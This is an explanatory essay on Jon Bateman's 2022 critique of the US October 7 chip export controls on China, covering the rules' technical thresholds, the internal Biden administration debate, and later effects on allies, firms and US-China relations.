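# Jon Bateman's "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China" and the 2022 US chip export controls

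## The October 2022 chip rules and the debate Bateman joined

"Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China" is an October 2022 essay in *Foreign Policy* magazine by the American policy analyst Jon Bateman. It discusses the export controls that the US Commerce Department announced on October 7 (the "October 7 rules"). The rules restrict sales to China of advanced computer chips, supercomputer components, and the machines that make advanced chips. The Biden administration gave military and human rights reasons for them. Bateman saw them as an attempt to hold back Chinese technology in general, which he thought was a mistake.

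By 2022 Bateman was a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. According to Carnegie's profile *Jon Bateman*, he had previously been a senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, worked on cyber strategy in the defense secretary's office, and served as an adviser and speechwriter to General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bateman (2020) had already warned, in *On Decoupling*, that calls to separate the United States from China obscured steep obstacles and unknown risks.

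### What the rules control

US export controls work mostly through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technical data, and anyone who wants to send a listed item to a restricted country must first get its permission. A control's effect therefore depends on how BIS decides applications. BIS had usually approved exports to China if both the goods and the buyer were civilian; in *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"*, Bateman (2022) quotes the department's statement of that policy. The October 7 rules introduced a "presumption of denial" for most of what they cover, meaning that BIS would refuse a licence by default.

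The Bureau of Industry and Security called the rules a series of "targeted updates" in its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). In *A Seismic Shift*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, called them the most expansive export control action in decades.

**AI chips** are processors built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), applies the new control to a chip only if it meets two conditions.

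One condition sets a processing power threshold of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, because a chip can usually do about twice as many operations on numbers half as long. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

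The other condition is the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting transfers to its working memory. The threshold is 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions. This speed matters because thousands of chips share the work of training a large AI model and constantly pass results to one another.

Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020 and became a standard chip for AI training, shows how the two conditions combine. Nvidia's published specifications give it 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 624 trillion at 8 bits:

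- 312 × 16 = 4,992
- 624 × 8 = 4,992

Either way, the A100 is about 4% over the processing limit. (Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for "sparse" calculations, which skip zeros, but BIS disregards those.) Its links to other A100s run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the limit, so the A100 needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power, 4,992, but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Adding the 64 gigabytes per second of its ordinary connection to the host computer brings the total to only 464. The A800 therefore met only one of the two conditions, and Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese buyers without a licence until BIS rewrote the threshold a year later. Those buyers got the A100's full processing power but lost some efficiency when they linked many chips.

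The control on **supercomputers** is based on use. An exporter who knows that a chip or computer part will go into a supercomputer in China needs a licence, even for many chips below the AI threshold. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is the volume of a 6,400-square-foot room filled with racks six and a half feet high. A data centre with the same capacity spread through a much larger hall would fall outside the definition.

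This part of the rules has the clearest military precedent. In 2015, BIS restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors in two supercomputers that US officials believed were supporting nuclear weapons work.

**Chipmaking tools** face two layers of control. BIS listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment, machines that lay down extremely thin films of metal such as cobalt and tungsten on a silicon wafer. It also placed a much wider control on factories. Any item within the reach of US export law, however ordinary, needs a licence if the exporter knows that it will help to develop or produce chips at a Chinese plant that makes any of the following:

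| Type of chip | What it does | Production that triggers the control |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Carries out calculations | Transistors that rise above the chip's surface ("non-planar"), or a process of 16/14 nanometres or less |
| DRAM | Holds data while a computer is using it | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less (half the spacing between repeated features) |
| NAND | Stores data when the power is off | 128 or more stacked layers of memory cells |

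If the exporter does not know what the plant makes, chipmaking equipment and materials still need a licence. So do goods that would help China build chipmaking tools of its own. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for Chinese-owned plants, but it reviews applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries. CSIS reports that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix quickly obtained one-year licences.

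**Help from US persons** is the most unusual item. Without a licence, US persons (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) may not ship, arrange the shipment of, or service equipment for those same advanced plants, even if US export law does not otherwise cover the equipment. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to maintain a Japanese machine in a Chinese 14-nanometre factory. Earlier rules of this kind generally applied only when the person knew that the work was contributing to weapons of mass destruction or another prohibited use. BIS argued that China's policy of merging its civilian and military industries had made this hard to know, so it required a licence whether or not anyone could identify the final use. CSIS counted at least 43 senior executives of Chinese chip firms who held US citizenship and immediately faced a choice between keeping it and keeping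 their jobs.

### The reach abroad

These controls would achieve little if they covered only goods made in America, since factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the world's advanced chips. Ordinary US export law applies to a foreign product sent to China only if it contains enough controlled American content. In Bateman's example, a Japanese computer that costs $1,000 falls under US control if controlled American components make up more than $250 of its value. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad, even those with no American content, if their makers used US technology, software or equipment, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses some.

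In 2020, the Trump administration applied a strict version of this rule to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and more than 150 of its affiliates. The October 7 rules extended the method from one company to whole categories of goods. The rule now applied to any chip above the AI threshold bound for China, so a Chinese firm that designs such a chip and has it made in Taiwan with American tools needs a US licence to import it. It also applied to parts for Chinese supercomputers and to a broad range of goods for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that can buy controlled goods only with a licence. The 28 include seven national supercomputing centres, several universities, and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Yitu.

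BIS put the rules into force in three steps, on October 7, 12 and 21, and invited public comment only afterwards, citing urgency.

### From a couple of generations to the largest possible lead

Three weeks before the rules were issued, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, described the change of aim behind them. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022), he told a technology conference that the United States had previously kept to a "sliding scale", aiming only to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. He said this no longer suited the times, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

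Under a sliding scale, China may buy better technology as the best American technology improves, so the gap stays roughly constant. The October 7 thresholds, however, are fixed, and each new generation of chips made elsewhere widens the gap unless BIS raises the limit. The world's leading chipmakers had reached the logic threshold of 16/14 nanometres in the mid-2010s and were at 5 nanometres by 2022, so that threshold was not far out of line with the old policy when BIS set it. But the control on AI chips was tight from the start, because the A100 was only one generation behind Nvidia's newest product.

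Sullivan also thought the measures against Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown that export controls could go beyond prevention to penalise adversaries and wear down their military capability over time. He presented this approach alongside domestic spending, including $52 billion for the American chip industry under the CHIPS Act. An industry observer quoted by CSIS called the resulting rules "a form of technology containment". Containment here means limiting a rival's overall power, as opposed to denying it particular weapons.

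### Three camps, and where Bateman stood

Bateman's Carnegie report on decoupling, published in April 2022, had already given his own answer to the question of how far to go. Technological decoupling means partly or completely reducing the US and Chinese technology sectors' dependence on each other, and it was already well under way. Bateman counted 130 Chinese entries on the Entity List in January 2018 (14% of the list) and 532 in March 2022 (29%). Chinese investors also filed fewer notices of planned deals with the US committee that screens foreign investment, down from 60 in 2017 to 17 in 2020, though Bateman thought heavier scrutiny was only one cause of the drop. He also stressed that officials could go much further without asking Congress, because terms such as "national security" are so elastic in US law.

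He sorted the American debate into three camps, a scheme he admitted was crude.

*Restrictionists* see US-China technology ties as zero-sum and tilted in Beijing's favour, and want to cut them quickly. They most fear complacency while there is still time to prevent Chinese dominance. Bateman's examples include Senator Tom Cotton, former Trump official Matt Pottinger, and Bateman's former boss, General Dunford. In 2019, Dunford voiced "great concern" that American firms working in China were indirectly helping its army.

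*Cooperationists* see the ties as good for both countries and fear overreaction. Bateman put much of American business in this group, including the chip industry's trade association, along with defenders of an open global internet and progressives such as Senator Bernie Sanders.

*Centrists* see both benefits and drawbacks and want selective curbs, a position often summed up as a "small yard, high fence". They worry about whether Washington is competent enough to strike the balance. They also want allies to adopt the same controls, because when only one country restricts sales, customers turn to suppliers elsewhere. Bateman counted himself a centrist.

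He argues for that position on the grounds that nobody can yet know how China's intentions or the new technologies will develop, so the United States should keep its options open. Investment in research, education and supply chains at home helps whether or not the two countries separate, so he makes it the main task. Restrictions act faster and can give that investment time to work, but they also cost American firms money and often affect more than their target. He would therefore keep them for technologies in which China is close to a unique, strategically significant and long-lasting advantage.

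Fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks met his test. Countries were about to buy equipment that would run for many years, Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE looked set to dominate the market, and he judged the American campaign against them reasonably successful. He also warned that each new restriction leads other governments and companies to act before the next one arrives, and strengthens the people in Washington who want more, so a modest policy can grow beyond what its makers intended. He proposed that the government say publicly where it meant to stop.

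The first step of this argument is the weakest. Bateman wrote that the existence of a heated debate is itself a reason for going slowly, but a restrictionist would answer that if the time to act is running out, going slowly means missing the chance. His test for restrictions partly answers this objection, but much then depends on which technologies pass it. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, wrote the report's foreword and disagreed there with Bateman's view that people may be overestimating the military importance of AI, saying he would take "the other side of that bet". If Schmidt is right, chips for AI belong in even a small yard of restricted technologies.

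In April Bateman had not asked for anything like the October 7 rules. He thought that chips were among the few truly strategic technologies, and that strong US controls on them already existed. To preserve the US military edge, he suggested that Washington consider new limits on hardware for drone swarms and *review* its sanctions on Chinese supercomputing organisations. Six months later the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened those sanctions. The bureau said it had consulted allies beforehand, but CSIS reports that officials acknowledged in briefings that none had committed to matching controls. In the spring Bateman thought that the Biden administration had kept most of Trump's restrictions while talking more like a centrist, and that Washington as a whole stood somewhere between the centrists and the restrictionists, but by mid-October he no longer thought so.

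## Did the rules aim to hold China back in general?

When Bateman wrote his essay, no official had yet described how the government reached its decision. He had to infer its aim from the rules themselves and from the way Washington introduced them. Geopolitical Economy Report's *US waging ‘unilateral’ economic and tech war to halt China’s rise* quotes the main steps of his argument. He starts from these claims:

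- The rules strike at Chinese capabilities "at a broad and fundamental level".
- The main damage to China will be economic, on a scale "well out of proportion" to the military and intelligence concerns that Washington cited.
- The government acted after "limited consultation" with partner countries and companies.

And he concludes:

- Washington has decided that "China's technological rise will be slowed at any price".
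- Restrictionists "have won the strategy debate inside the Biden administration", and the centrists and technocrats have lost it.
- This mindset "all but guarantees a continued march toward broad-based technological decoupling".

Bateman wrote that the United States had already been waging "low-grade economic warfare" against China for at least four years, through tariffs, investment blocks, visa limits and export controls. But he thought Trump's measures were too scattered to show what the United States wanted, while Biden's were "more systematic".

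Bateman draws his main conclusions about what officials wanted from claims about what the rules do and how they came about. The rules' effects are weak evidence of officials' aims if officials with different aims would have produced the same effects. So it helps to ask what the government would have done if it had cared only about China's armed forces.

### What a purely military policy would have looked like

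A rule aimed only at China's military would probably have been quite broad too. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, point out that the United States had for decades banned exports to China of anything designed for weapons, and of ordinary goods that the government knew would go into weapons. (Wolf was the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export controls from 2010 to 2017.) Any new control therefore had to fall on commercial products.

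Controls directed only at military buyers had also worked badly. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed the Chinese army's purchasing records for March to December 2020. According to The Wire China's *Semiconductor Shakeup* (2022), almost all the AI chips the army acquired came from American companies, in each case through a Chinese intermediary. The records showed no contracts for Chinese-made AI chips. The Los Angeles Times (2022) explained that Washington has no control over where a chip goes once it is in China.

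Gregory Allen, then director of an AI project at CSIS, gives an older example in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022). After the 2015 restrictions on the National University of Defense Technology, the university still got the banned Intel processors through shell companies and built world-leading supercomputers with them. In Allen's account, China's merging of civilian and military industry led the Biden administration to conclude that the only realistic way to keep high-end chips from the army was to stop selling them to anyone in China.

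This answers Bateman well on AI chips and supercomputers, but less well on memory chips and chipmaking tools. Apple had recently been considering the Chinese memory maker YMTC as a supplier for iPhones sold in China. Allen thinks the US government was trying to put YMTC's most advanced plants out of business, along with the 14-nanometre production line of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. That would push China back from where it already stood, whereas the old policy had only tried to keep it a couple of generations behind. As Rasser and Wolf describe it, the ban on American parts for Chinese-made chipmaking tools applies even to tools for making the oldest types of chip.

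Rasser and Wolf defend even this on military grounds, arguing that the existence of a Chinese industry able to produce advanced chips and supercomputers is a security risk, "regardless of any particular application, end user, or end use". If they are right, protecting the US military edge requires holding back a whole civilian industry, and little remains of Bateman's contrast between a security measure and an economic one. The rules alone don't show whether officials wanted to hold back the industry for its own sake or only to protect the military edge.

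### What the government left alone

Officials passed up some easy ways to hurt the Chinese economy as a whole, which suggests that this was not their aim. Plants in China accounted for 16% of the world's chipmaking capacity in 2021, and Allen notes that they overwhelmingly made older kinds of chip, for products such as washing machines and cars. The rules left most of this production unrestricted. China could also still buy powerful chips designed to work in a single machine, such as those in game consoles. Allen contrasts this with the controls that the United States and its allies placed on Russia earlier in 2022 to cause recession and inflation.

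The omissions are evidence against a general wish to harm China's economy. They are weaker evidence against Bateman's conclusion that Washington wanted to slow China's *technological* rise, because a government with that aim would also concentrate on the most advanced chips. Rasser and Wolf mention that some defence systems use older chips, so a policy aimed at China's existing weapons would have had some reason to include those chips. The cutoff BIS chose makes more sense if officials were thinking about AI and future computing power.

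Alan Estevez, who headed BIS at the time, later gave this reason in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, saying that AI would drive the future of military operations. Chips have far more civilian users than military ones, so almost any control that works will do more damage to commerce than to the army. Whether that damage is out of proportion, as Bateman claims, depends on how much the military effect matters, and so on whether Estevez is right about AI. Bateman had already suggested that people might be overestimating AI's military importance. Rasser and Wolf say that most of the military details are classified, which makes it hard for outsiders to check either view.

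The comparison is also incomplete, because it weighs the damage only against military and intelligence concerns, and the government had cited human rights too. A senior Commerce official, quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington Raises Stakes in War on Chinese Technology* (2022), said that China was using these capabilities to "monitor, track, and surveil their own citizens". Even if Bateman is right that the damage was excessive, this would show only that officials were prepared to accept it, perhaps with regret.

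### How much Washington consulted

The claim about consultation needs correcting. According to Rasser and Wolf, White House officials had been discussing limits on chipmaking equipment with the Dutch and Japanese governments since Biden's inauguration in January 2021, but had not reached agreement. The Netherlands already blocked sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, but it did not accept that the threat justified controls starting at 16/14 nanometres. Japan was more sympathetic but had no incentive to act without the Dutch. Washington then imposed its controls first, partly to show that it would accept losses for its own toolmakers before asking other countries to do the same.

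American companies also lobbied the administration. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia interviewed thirty-three former Biden officials for a Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of the administration's China policy, and one described the lobbying by Nvidia and other firms as a "scorched-earth campaign". In late August 2022, the government privately told Nvidia that it was restricting the company's best chips. But officials kept the full plan fairly secret to hide its scale from China. They had a practical reason, because Chinese firms, expecting new controls, were already buying far more chipmaking equipment than they needed, according to Allen.

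So the allies and the companies had plenty of chances to object, and the government overruled them. Bateman wrote that the lack of consultation was "proving" that the quest to hobble China ranked above its diplomatic and economic repercussions. Overruled objections support that conclusion better than a lack of consultation does, because officials who go ahead knowing that their allies won't join them and that American firms expect heavy losses have made their priorities fairly clear. Bateman is right about the ranking, but it doesn't tell us why officials chose it, and a government that feared Chinese weapons might have done the same.

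### "Small yard, high fence"

Officials denied wanting to hold China back in general. In May 2022, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that the United States did not seek to "block China from its role as a major power" or to stop its economy from growing. On October 13, six days after the rules came out, Sullivan used the centrists' slogan, "small yard, high fence", to describe the policy.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, continued to describe the controls as narrow for the rest of Biden's term. Export Compliance Daily's *National Security Adviser Explains Delay on Outbound Investment Rules* (2023) reports that in April 2023 he called them "carefully tailored restrictions", said they would stay focused on technologies that could "tilt the military balance", and added, "We are not cutting off trade." Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling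 Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) reports that by October 2024 he was saying that the yard of restricted technologies was still small and that the government was "not looking to expand it needlessly". He thought it would be a mistake to return to the Cold War, when rivals hardly traded.

This defence responds to a charge of complete decoupling, but Bateman had said only that the country was marching towards broad decoupling. The slogan is also consistent with Sullivan's earlier statement that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. The size of the yard refers to how many technologies the government restricts, so a policy can restrict only a few and still aim to put China as far behind as possible in them. But a yard that contains advanced chips isn't all that small, since hospitals and carmakers need them as well as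 armies. One former senior official told Chivvis and Hsia that the phrase meant "too many things to too many people, even within the administration".

### Same description, different verdicts

Many other analysts described the government's aim much as Bateman did, and some approved. Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, called the policy "technological containment, pure and simple" in *Biden's Chip Limits on China Mark a War of High-Tech Attrition*. He argued that it is hard to check a rival geopolitically without also weakening its economy, and that the Biden team had been slow to see that the United States could not win just by advancing faster. Allen wrote that Washington was now strangling large segments of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". In the same article he called the policy "astutely targeted" and asked for several gaps to be closed.

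Others accepted the description but were critical or doubtful of the policy. The economist Dani Rodrik, writing in November 2022, objected to the measures, which he thought aimed to prevent China's rise as a high-tech power. A 2023 commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) took the goal to be stopping Chinese chip development "in its tracks" and warned that key elements of the policy would probably backfire. *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet* (2022), by Bateman's Carnegie colleague Sheehan, also described an attempt to "fatally undermine" China's chipmaking.

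A reader can therefore accept everything Bateman says about what the government wanted and still think he was wrong to oppose it. To show that trying to hold China back is a mistake, Bateman needs a further argument about the harm it would do.

The agreement among these writers is weaker evidence than it may look, because they were mostly interpreting the same rules and the same speech by Sullivan. They also disagree about how broadly the government wanted to hold China back. Allen limits the aim to AI and advanced chips, and says the policy is not decoupling "(yet)". Brands thinks Washington wanted to hinder China's economic dynamism as well as its military. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes furthest, concluding that American actions now seemed intended to block China's rise as a major power. The rules fit Allen's interpretation best. The broader interpretations also require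 assuming that a country without the best AI and chips falls behind in everything else.

### Who won inside the administration

Some of the officials behind the rules believed something close to that. Chivvis and Hsia's account is the best evidence of what the government intended, because it draws on people who took part, and most of it supports Bateman.

The technology staff of the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, pushed for the rules. Several of its leading figures, including senior director for technology Tarun Chhabra, had come from CSET, where researchers had been working on chip controls since the Trump years. They believed that AI's abilities would grow exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. They also expected AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology to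 give outsized economic and military gains to whichever country got them first. Officials told Chivvis and Hsia that restrictions were essential to winning the race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. They thought it would reshape economies, politics and society as well as war. BIS gave a much narrower justification in public.

Cabinet-level officials approved the general approach in the summer of 2021, and the NSC staff had a plan for the first controls by the end of that year. The agencies didn't settle their argument over how far to go until October 2022. They all agreed that some controls were necessary, but the NSC, the Pentagon and the State and Energy Departments wanted stronger ones, while the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative were more reluctant.

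The Treasury made the fullest case for restraint. Its officials expected China to catch up whatever the United States did. They preferred to keep it dependent on American technology for as long as possible, which would give Washington leverage in later negotiations over AI. They thought that if the United States cut off the best chips, Beijing would put more effort into making its own, and China might end up about as capable and much less dependent. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department would have to issue the rules, also leaned toward restraint.

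The NSC staff replied that Xi Jinping was already trying to replace American technology, so China's dependence on it would not last, and that meanwhile American sales were helping China's army and state hackers develop AI. They also relied on research by CSET and a congressional commission on AI, which had found that China lacked the expertise to build the necessary machines. If that was right, the Treasury was wrong to assume that China would catch up regardless.

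Biden sided with the NSC "hard-liners", as Chivvis and Hsia call them. China's angry reaction to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 then helped with the timing. One official said the reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger".

Bateman was therefore right that the more cautious side had lost, at least on chips, but it is less clear that *restrictionists* in his sense had won. The NSC staff did treat advanced computing as a zero-sum contest, but the study does not show that they wanted to cut technology ties in general. Chivvis and Hsia give a military reason for Biden's own choice: it was common sense not to give China technology that could endanger American lives. And a month after the rules came out, Biden met Xi in Bali and agreed to new talks on climate, health and food security.

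On the broader aim, though, the study's conclusion is close to Bateman's. Chivvis and Hsia conclude that the government's goal had widened from keeping military technology from China to preserving "an outsized U.S. advantage in general-purpose technological capabilities", above all advanced computing, and that the government expected this advantage to compound over time. They warn that officials interviewed years later may flatter themselves. Since Bateman also worked at Carnegie, a reader might want a second account from elsewhere. But the officials had little reason to invent a wider aim than the one they had defended in public.

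Bateman expected harsher steps because of the mindset he saw behind the rules. His reasoning has some merit, since the goal of the largest possible lead has no clear stopping point. Chivvis and Hsia also found a more ordinary reason to expect harsher steps. The long argument between the agencies had made the White House more cautious, and officials decided to start with more limited controls and update them every year as chips improved. Resistance from the Treasury and industry therefore slowed the policy, but it also led to yearly updates that could tighten it.

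## The costs and escalation Bateman warned of, and what followed

Most of the forecasts in Bateman's October 2022 essay were about Washington. He expected it to keep decoupling from China and to slow China's technological rise "at any price". He also complained, in a line that Geopolitical Economy Report quotes, that it had "strong-armed others into compliance". He described the likely costs more fully in an NPR interview on January 17, 2023, which Iowa Public Radio's *The U.S. seeks to cut off China from Dutch semiconductors* transcribes. If the United States cut technology ties too fast and too far, he said, it could:

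- leave American companies at a disadvantage, and make it harder for them to get the money and talent they need to stay ahead
- alienate friendly countries such as the Netherlands, whose companies the restrictions hit as hard as American ones
- make it harder to work with China on climate and public health and, "in the worst case, to avoid a war"

Bateman also thought duplicating supply chains the world had shared would be very costly. He presented most of these harms as risks, so a few good years wouldn't refute him. But enough has happened since to see which harms occurred, how large they were, and whether the chip controls caused them.

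### Allies

The Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, was visiting the White House that week, partly to discuss chips. Ten days later American, Dutch and Japanese officials reached an agreement in Washington, but none of the three governments published it. On March 31, 2023, Japan announced that it would require export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the rule took effect on July 23. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for lithography machines, and on September 1 the Netherlands began requiring export licences for the better models of the previous generation as well.

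So the two most important allies joined within a year, which counts against the idea that acting alone would drive them away, but they did not join freely. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes the Dutch limits to "significant pressure from the U.S." The pressure continued in October 2023, when BIS claimed control over two older ASML models if they contained any American parts and were going to advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch government took over the licensing of those models a year later.

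Despite the agreement, ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022 to €7.3 billion in 2023 and €10.2 billion in 2024, because Chinese firms were stocking up and buying machines for making older kinds of chips. ASML expected the controls to reduce its 2024 sales to China by 10–15%.

South Korea had more reason to complain. In October 2023 BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix open-ended permission to bring American equipment into their Chinese plants. The Trump administration withdrew it in August 2025 and replaced it with yearly approvals, so both companies now depend on the discretion of US officials to equip factories that cost them billions.

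Some in Congress want to go further with the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools that would use the foreign direct product rule to compel allies to match American controls. Tech Policy Press links the proposal to a concern that the US is losing leverage over European and Japanese toolmakers. Bateman was right about the strong-arming, but the allies have mostly gone along with it so far.

### American companies

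The Lowy Institute's *The chips are down for China* reports that the world's chipmakers lost more than $240 billion in market value in the first week after the controls, and that Nvidia expected to lose $400 million of revenue that quarter. One week's share prices don't reliably show lasting damage, especially in a year when technology shares were falling anyway.

Crosignani and his co-authors offer a more careful estimate, though for an older kind of control. They studied what happened to American suppliers when BIS added their Chinese customers to the Entity List or two similar lists. They collected these additions by hand, finding 732 separate Chinese organisations, and used a commercial database of business relationships to identify their American suppliers. They then compared those suppliers with others of similar size in the same industry.

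They estimated how each stock would normally have moved with the market and counted only the difference. Suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than expected in the twenty days after an announcement. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value and all suppliers together $130 billion.

The suppliers also cut ties with Chinese customers that were not listed. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), the researchers' own summary on Liberty Street Economics, reports that suppliers ended 50–75% more of their relationships with Chinese customers of any kind and formed 60–68% fewer new ones. They may have feared that an unlisted buyer would pass goods on to a listed one, which could make the supplier liable. In the following three years, they found no replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The listed Chinese firms turned to Chinese suppliers and bought more from foreign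 suppliers that the controls did not cover.

This is good evidence for part of Bateman's warning. The suppliers' revenue, profits and employment fell, and banks tightened their lending. In *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli also found that fund managers responded to such controls by selling shares in companies that export to China. But Bateman worried that American firms would lose the means to stay ahead, and the suppliers did not significantly cut capital spending. The authors infer that the controls did little to change long-term investment opportunities.

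Their figures also don't measure the cost of the October 7 rules. Most of the data come from before October 2022, and a listing cuts off a particular customer, whereas the rules cut off whole categories of product.

Nvidia had more to lose from those rules than almost anyone. China's share of its revenue fell from 26% in the year to January 2022 to 13% in the year to January 2025. But its total revenue grew from $27 billion to $130 billion over the same period, so its sales to China more than doubled in dollars. For much of that time customers wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could make, so it could sell the chips it couldn't sell to China elsewhere.

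American toolmakers did better than they expected, too. Lam Research predicted in October 2022 that the rules would cost it $2–2.5 billion in sales the next year, but in the year to June 2024 China provided 42% of its revenue, as Chinese plants bought machines that the rules did not restrict. These companies might have earned even more without the controls, and the AI boom may have hidden that loss, but it is hard to argue that they ran short of money.

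### China's countermeasures

In the NPR interview, Bateman said that China was making "similar moves", and over the next three years it made some that caused harm.

| China's measure | What had just happened | Likeliest trigger |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023: tells operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, an American memory chip maker | China opened its review of Micron on March 31, the day Japan announced its controls | Chip controls |
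| July 2023: announces licences for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and fibre optics | The Netherlands had published its controls three days earlier | Chip controls |
| December 2024: bans sales of both metals to the United States | BIS had announced new chip controls the day before | Chip controls |
| April 2025: requires licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals used in strong magnets | Trump had announced tariffs on most of the world two days earlier | Tariffs |
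| October 2025: adds five more rare earths, and controls foreign goods that contain Chinese ones | Ten days earlier BIS had extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Wider export controls, and bargaining before a summit |

The triggers in the table are inferred, mostly from timing. Beijing justified the measures against Micron and the first metal controls on security grounds and did not call them retaliation. It was more open about its motives for the October 2025 rules, when its commerce ministry complained of several American steps since talks in Madrid the month before. But those rules were so elaborate that Beijing had probably begun drafting them before the American step that preceded them.

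Micron estimated that it could lose about half its sales to companies based in China, or a little over a tenth of its worldwide revenue. China's rare-earth licensing rules of April 2025 did much wider damage. Magnets became so scarce that Ford had to shut a Chicago car plant for a week. These rules hurt the United States more than any other measure, but they were a response to tariffs, so they are poor evidence for a warning about chip controls.

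The October 2025 rules are closer to Bateman's subject. China claimed control over some foreign products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, and over others if their makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology. This closely resembles the foreign direct product rule. China also promised case-by-case review for rare earths going into logic chips of 14 nanometres or less, which is close to BIS's threshold. The October 7 rules gave Beijing a detailed model for such controls, but not the idea itself, since a Chinese law of 2020 had already allowed controls that reached abroad.

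### Relations with Beijing

China broke off climate talks and several military contacts in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and two months before the chip rules. Relations got worse in February 2023, when the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Relations later improved, even though the chip controls stayed in place.

Three members of Biden's cabinet visited Beijing that summer. BIS tightened the chip rules on October 17, but Xi still came to California four weeks later to meet Biden. The two leaders agreed to restore military contacts, work together against the trade in fentanyl ingredients and start talks on AI. Their governments had just issued a joint climate statement that covered methane as well as carbon dioxide. In Lima a year later, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The chapter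 on this period in the Carnegie Endowment study of Biden's China policy is titled "Moves in the Right Direction".

The thaw shows that cooperation was still possible under the chip controls. Bateman had said only that it would become harder, and on science he seems to have been right. When the two governments renewed their scientific cooperation agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies.

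The danger of war is harder to assess. In September 2023 the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, noted the diplomatic opening but thought the risk of conflict was growing. It argued that US efforts to exclude China from strategic industries threatened its leaders' "core concerns of regime legitimacy, national security, and economic growth". The Asan Forum suggests that the Biden years may come to be seen as the last short period of relative stability. No war had broken out by December 2026, but that is weak evidence about a risk that was small to begin with. The clearest breakdowns in contact had more to do with Taiwan than with chips. In July 2024, for example, China suspended nuclear arms control talks over US weapons sales to the island.

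### How high a price?

For the rest of Biden's term, policy developed roughly as Bateman expected. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) published a revised rule that October, dropping the condition on links between chips that had left Nvidia's A800 outside the controls. BIS also added a measure called performance density, a chip's processing power divided by its area in square millimetres, so that companies could not avoid the limit by combining many small, powerful chips.

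Nvidia again designed a product to fit. Its H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

- processing power: 148 × 16 = 2,368
- performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

For a chip like this the limits were 2,400 and 3.2, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It extended the controls to more chipmaking tools, including some made abroad, and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies AI chips with data. A month later, the outgoing administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for AI chips that would have covered the whole world. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes how a policy that officials had presented as narrow grew to cover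 large segments of the chip and advanced computing industries.

Trump's second administration was much less consistent. In April 2025 it told Nvidia the H20 needed a licence after all, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In May the administration announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In July it let H20 sales resume, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said resuming sales was part of a deal to get Chinese magnets. He also wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. The Treasury had made a similar argument for keeping China dependent, but lost that debate in 2022.

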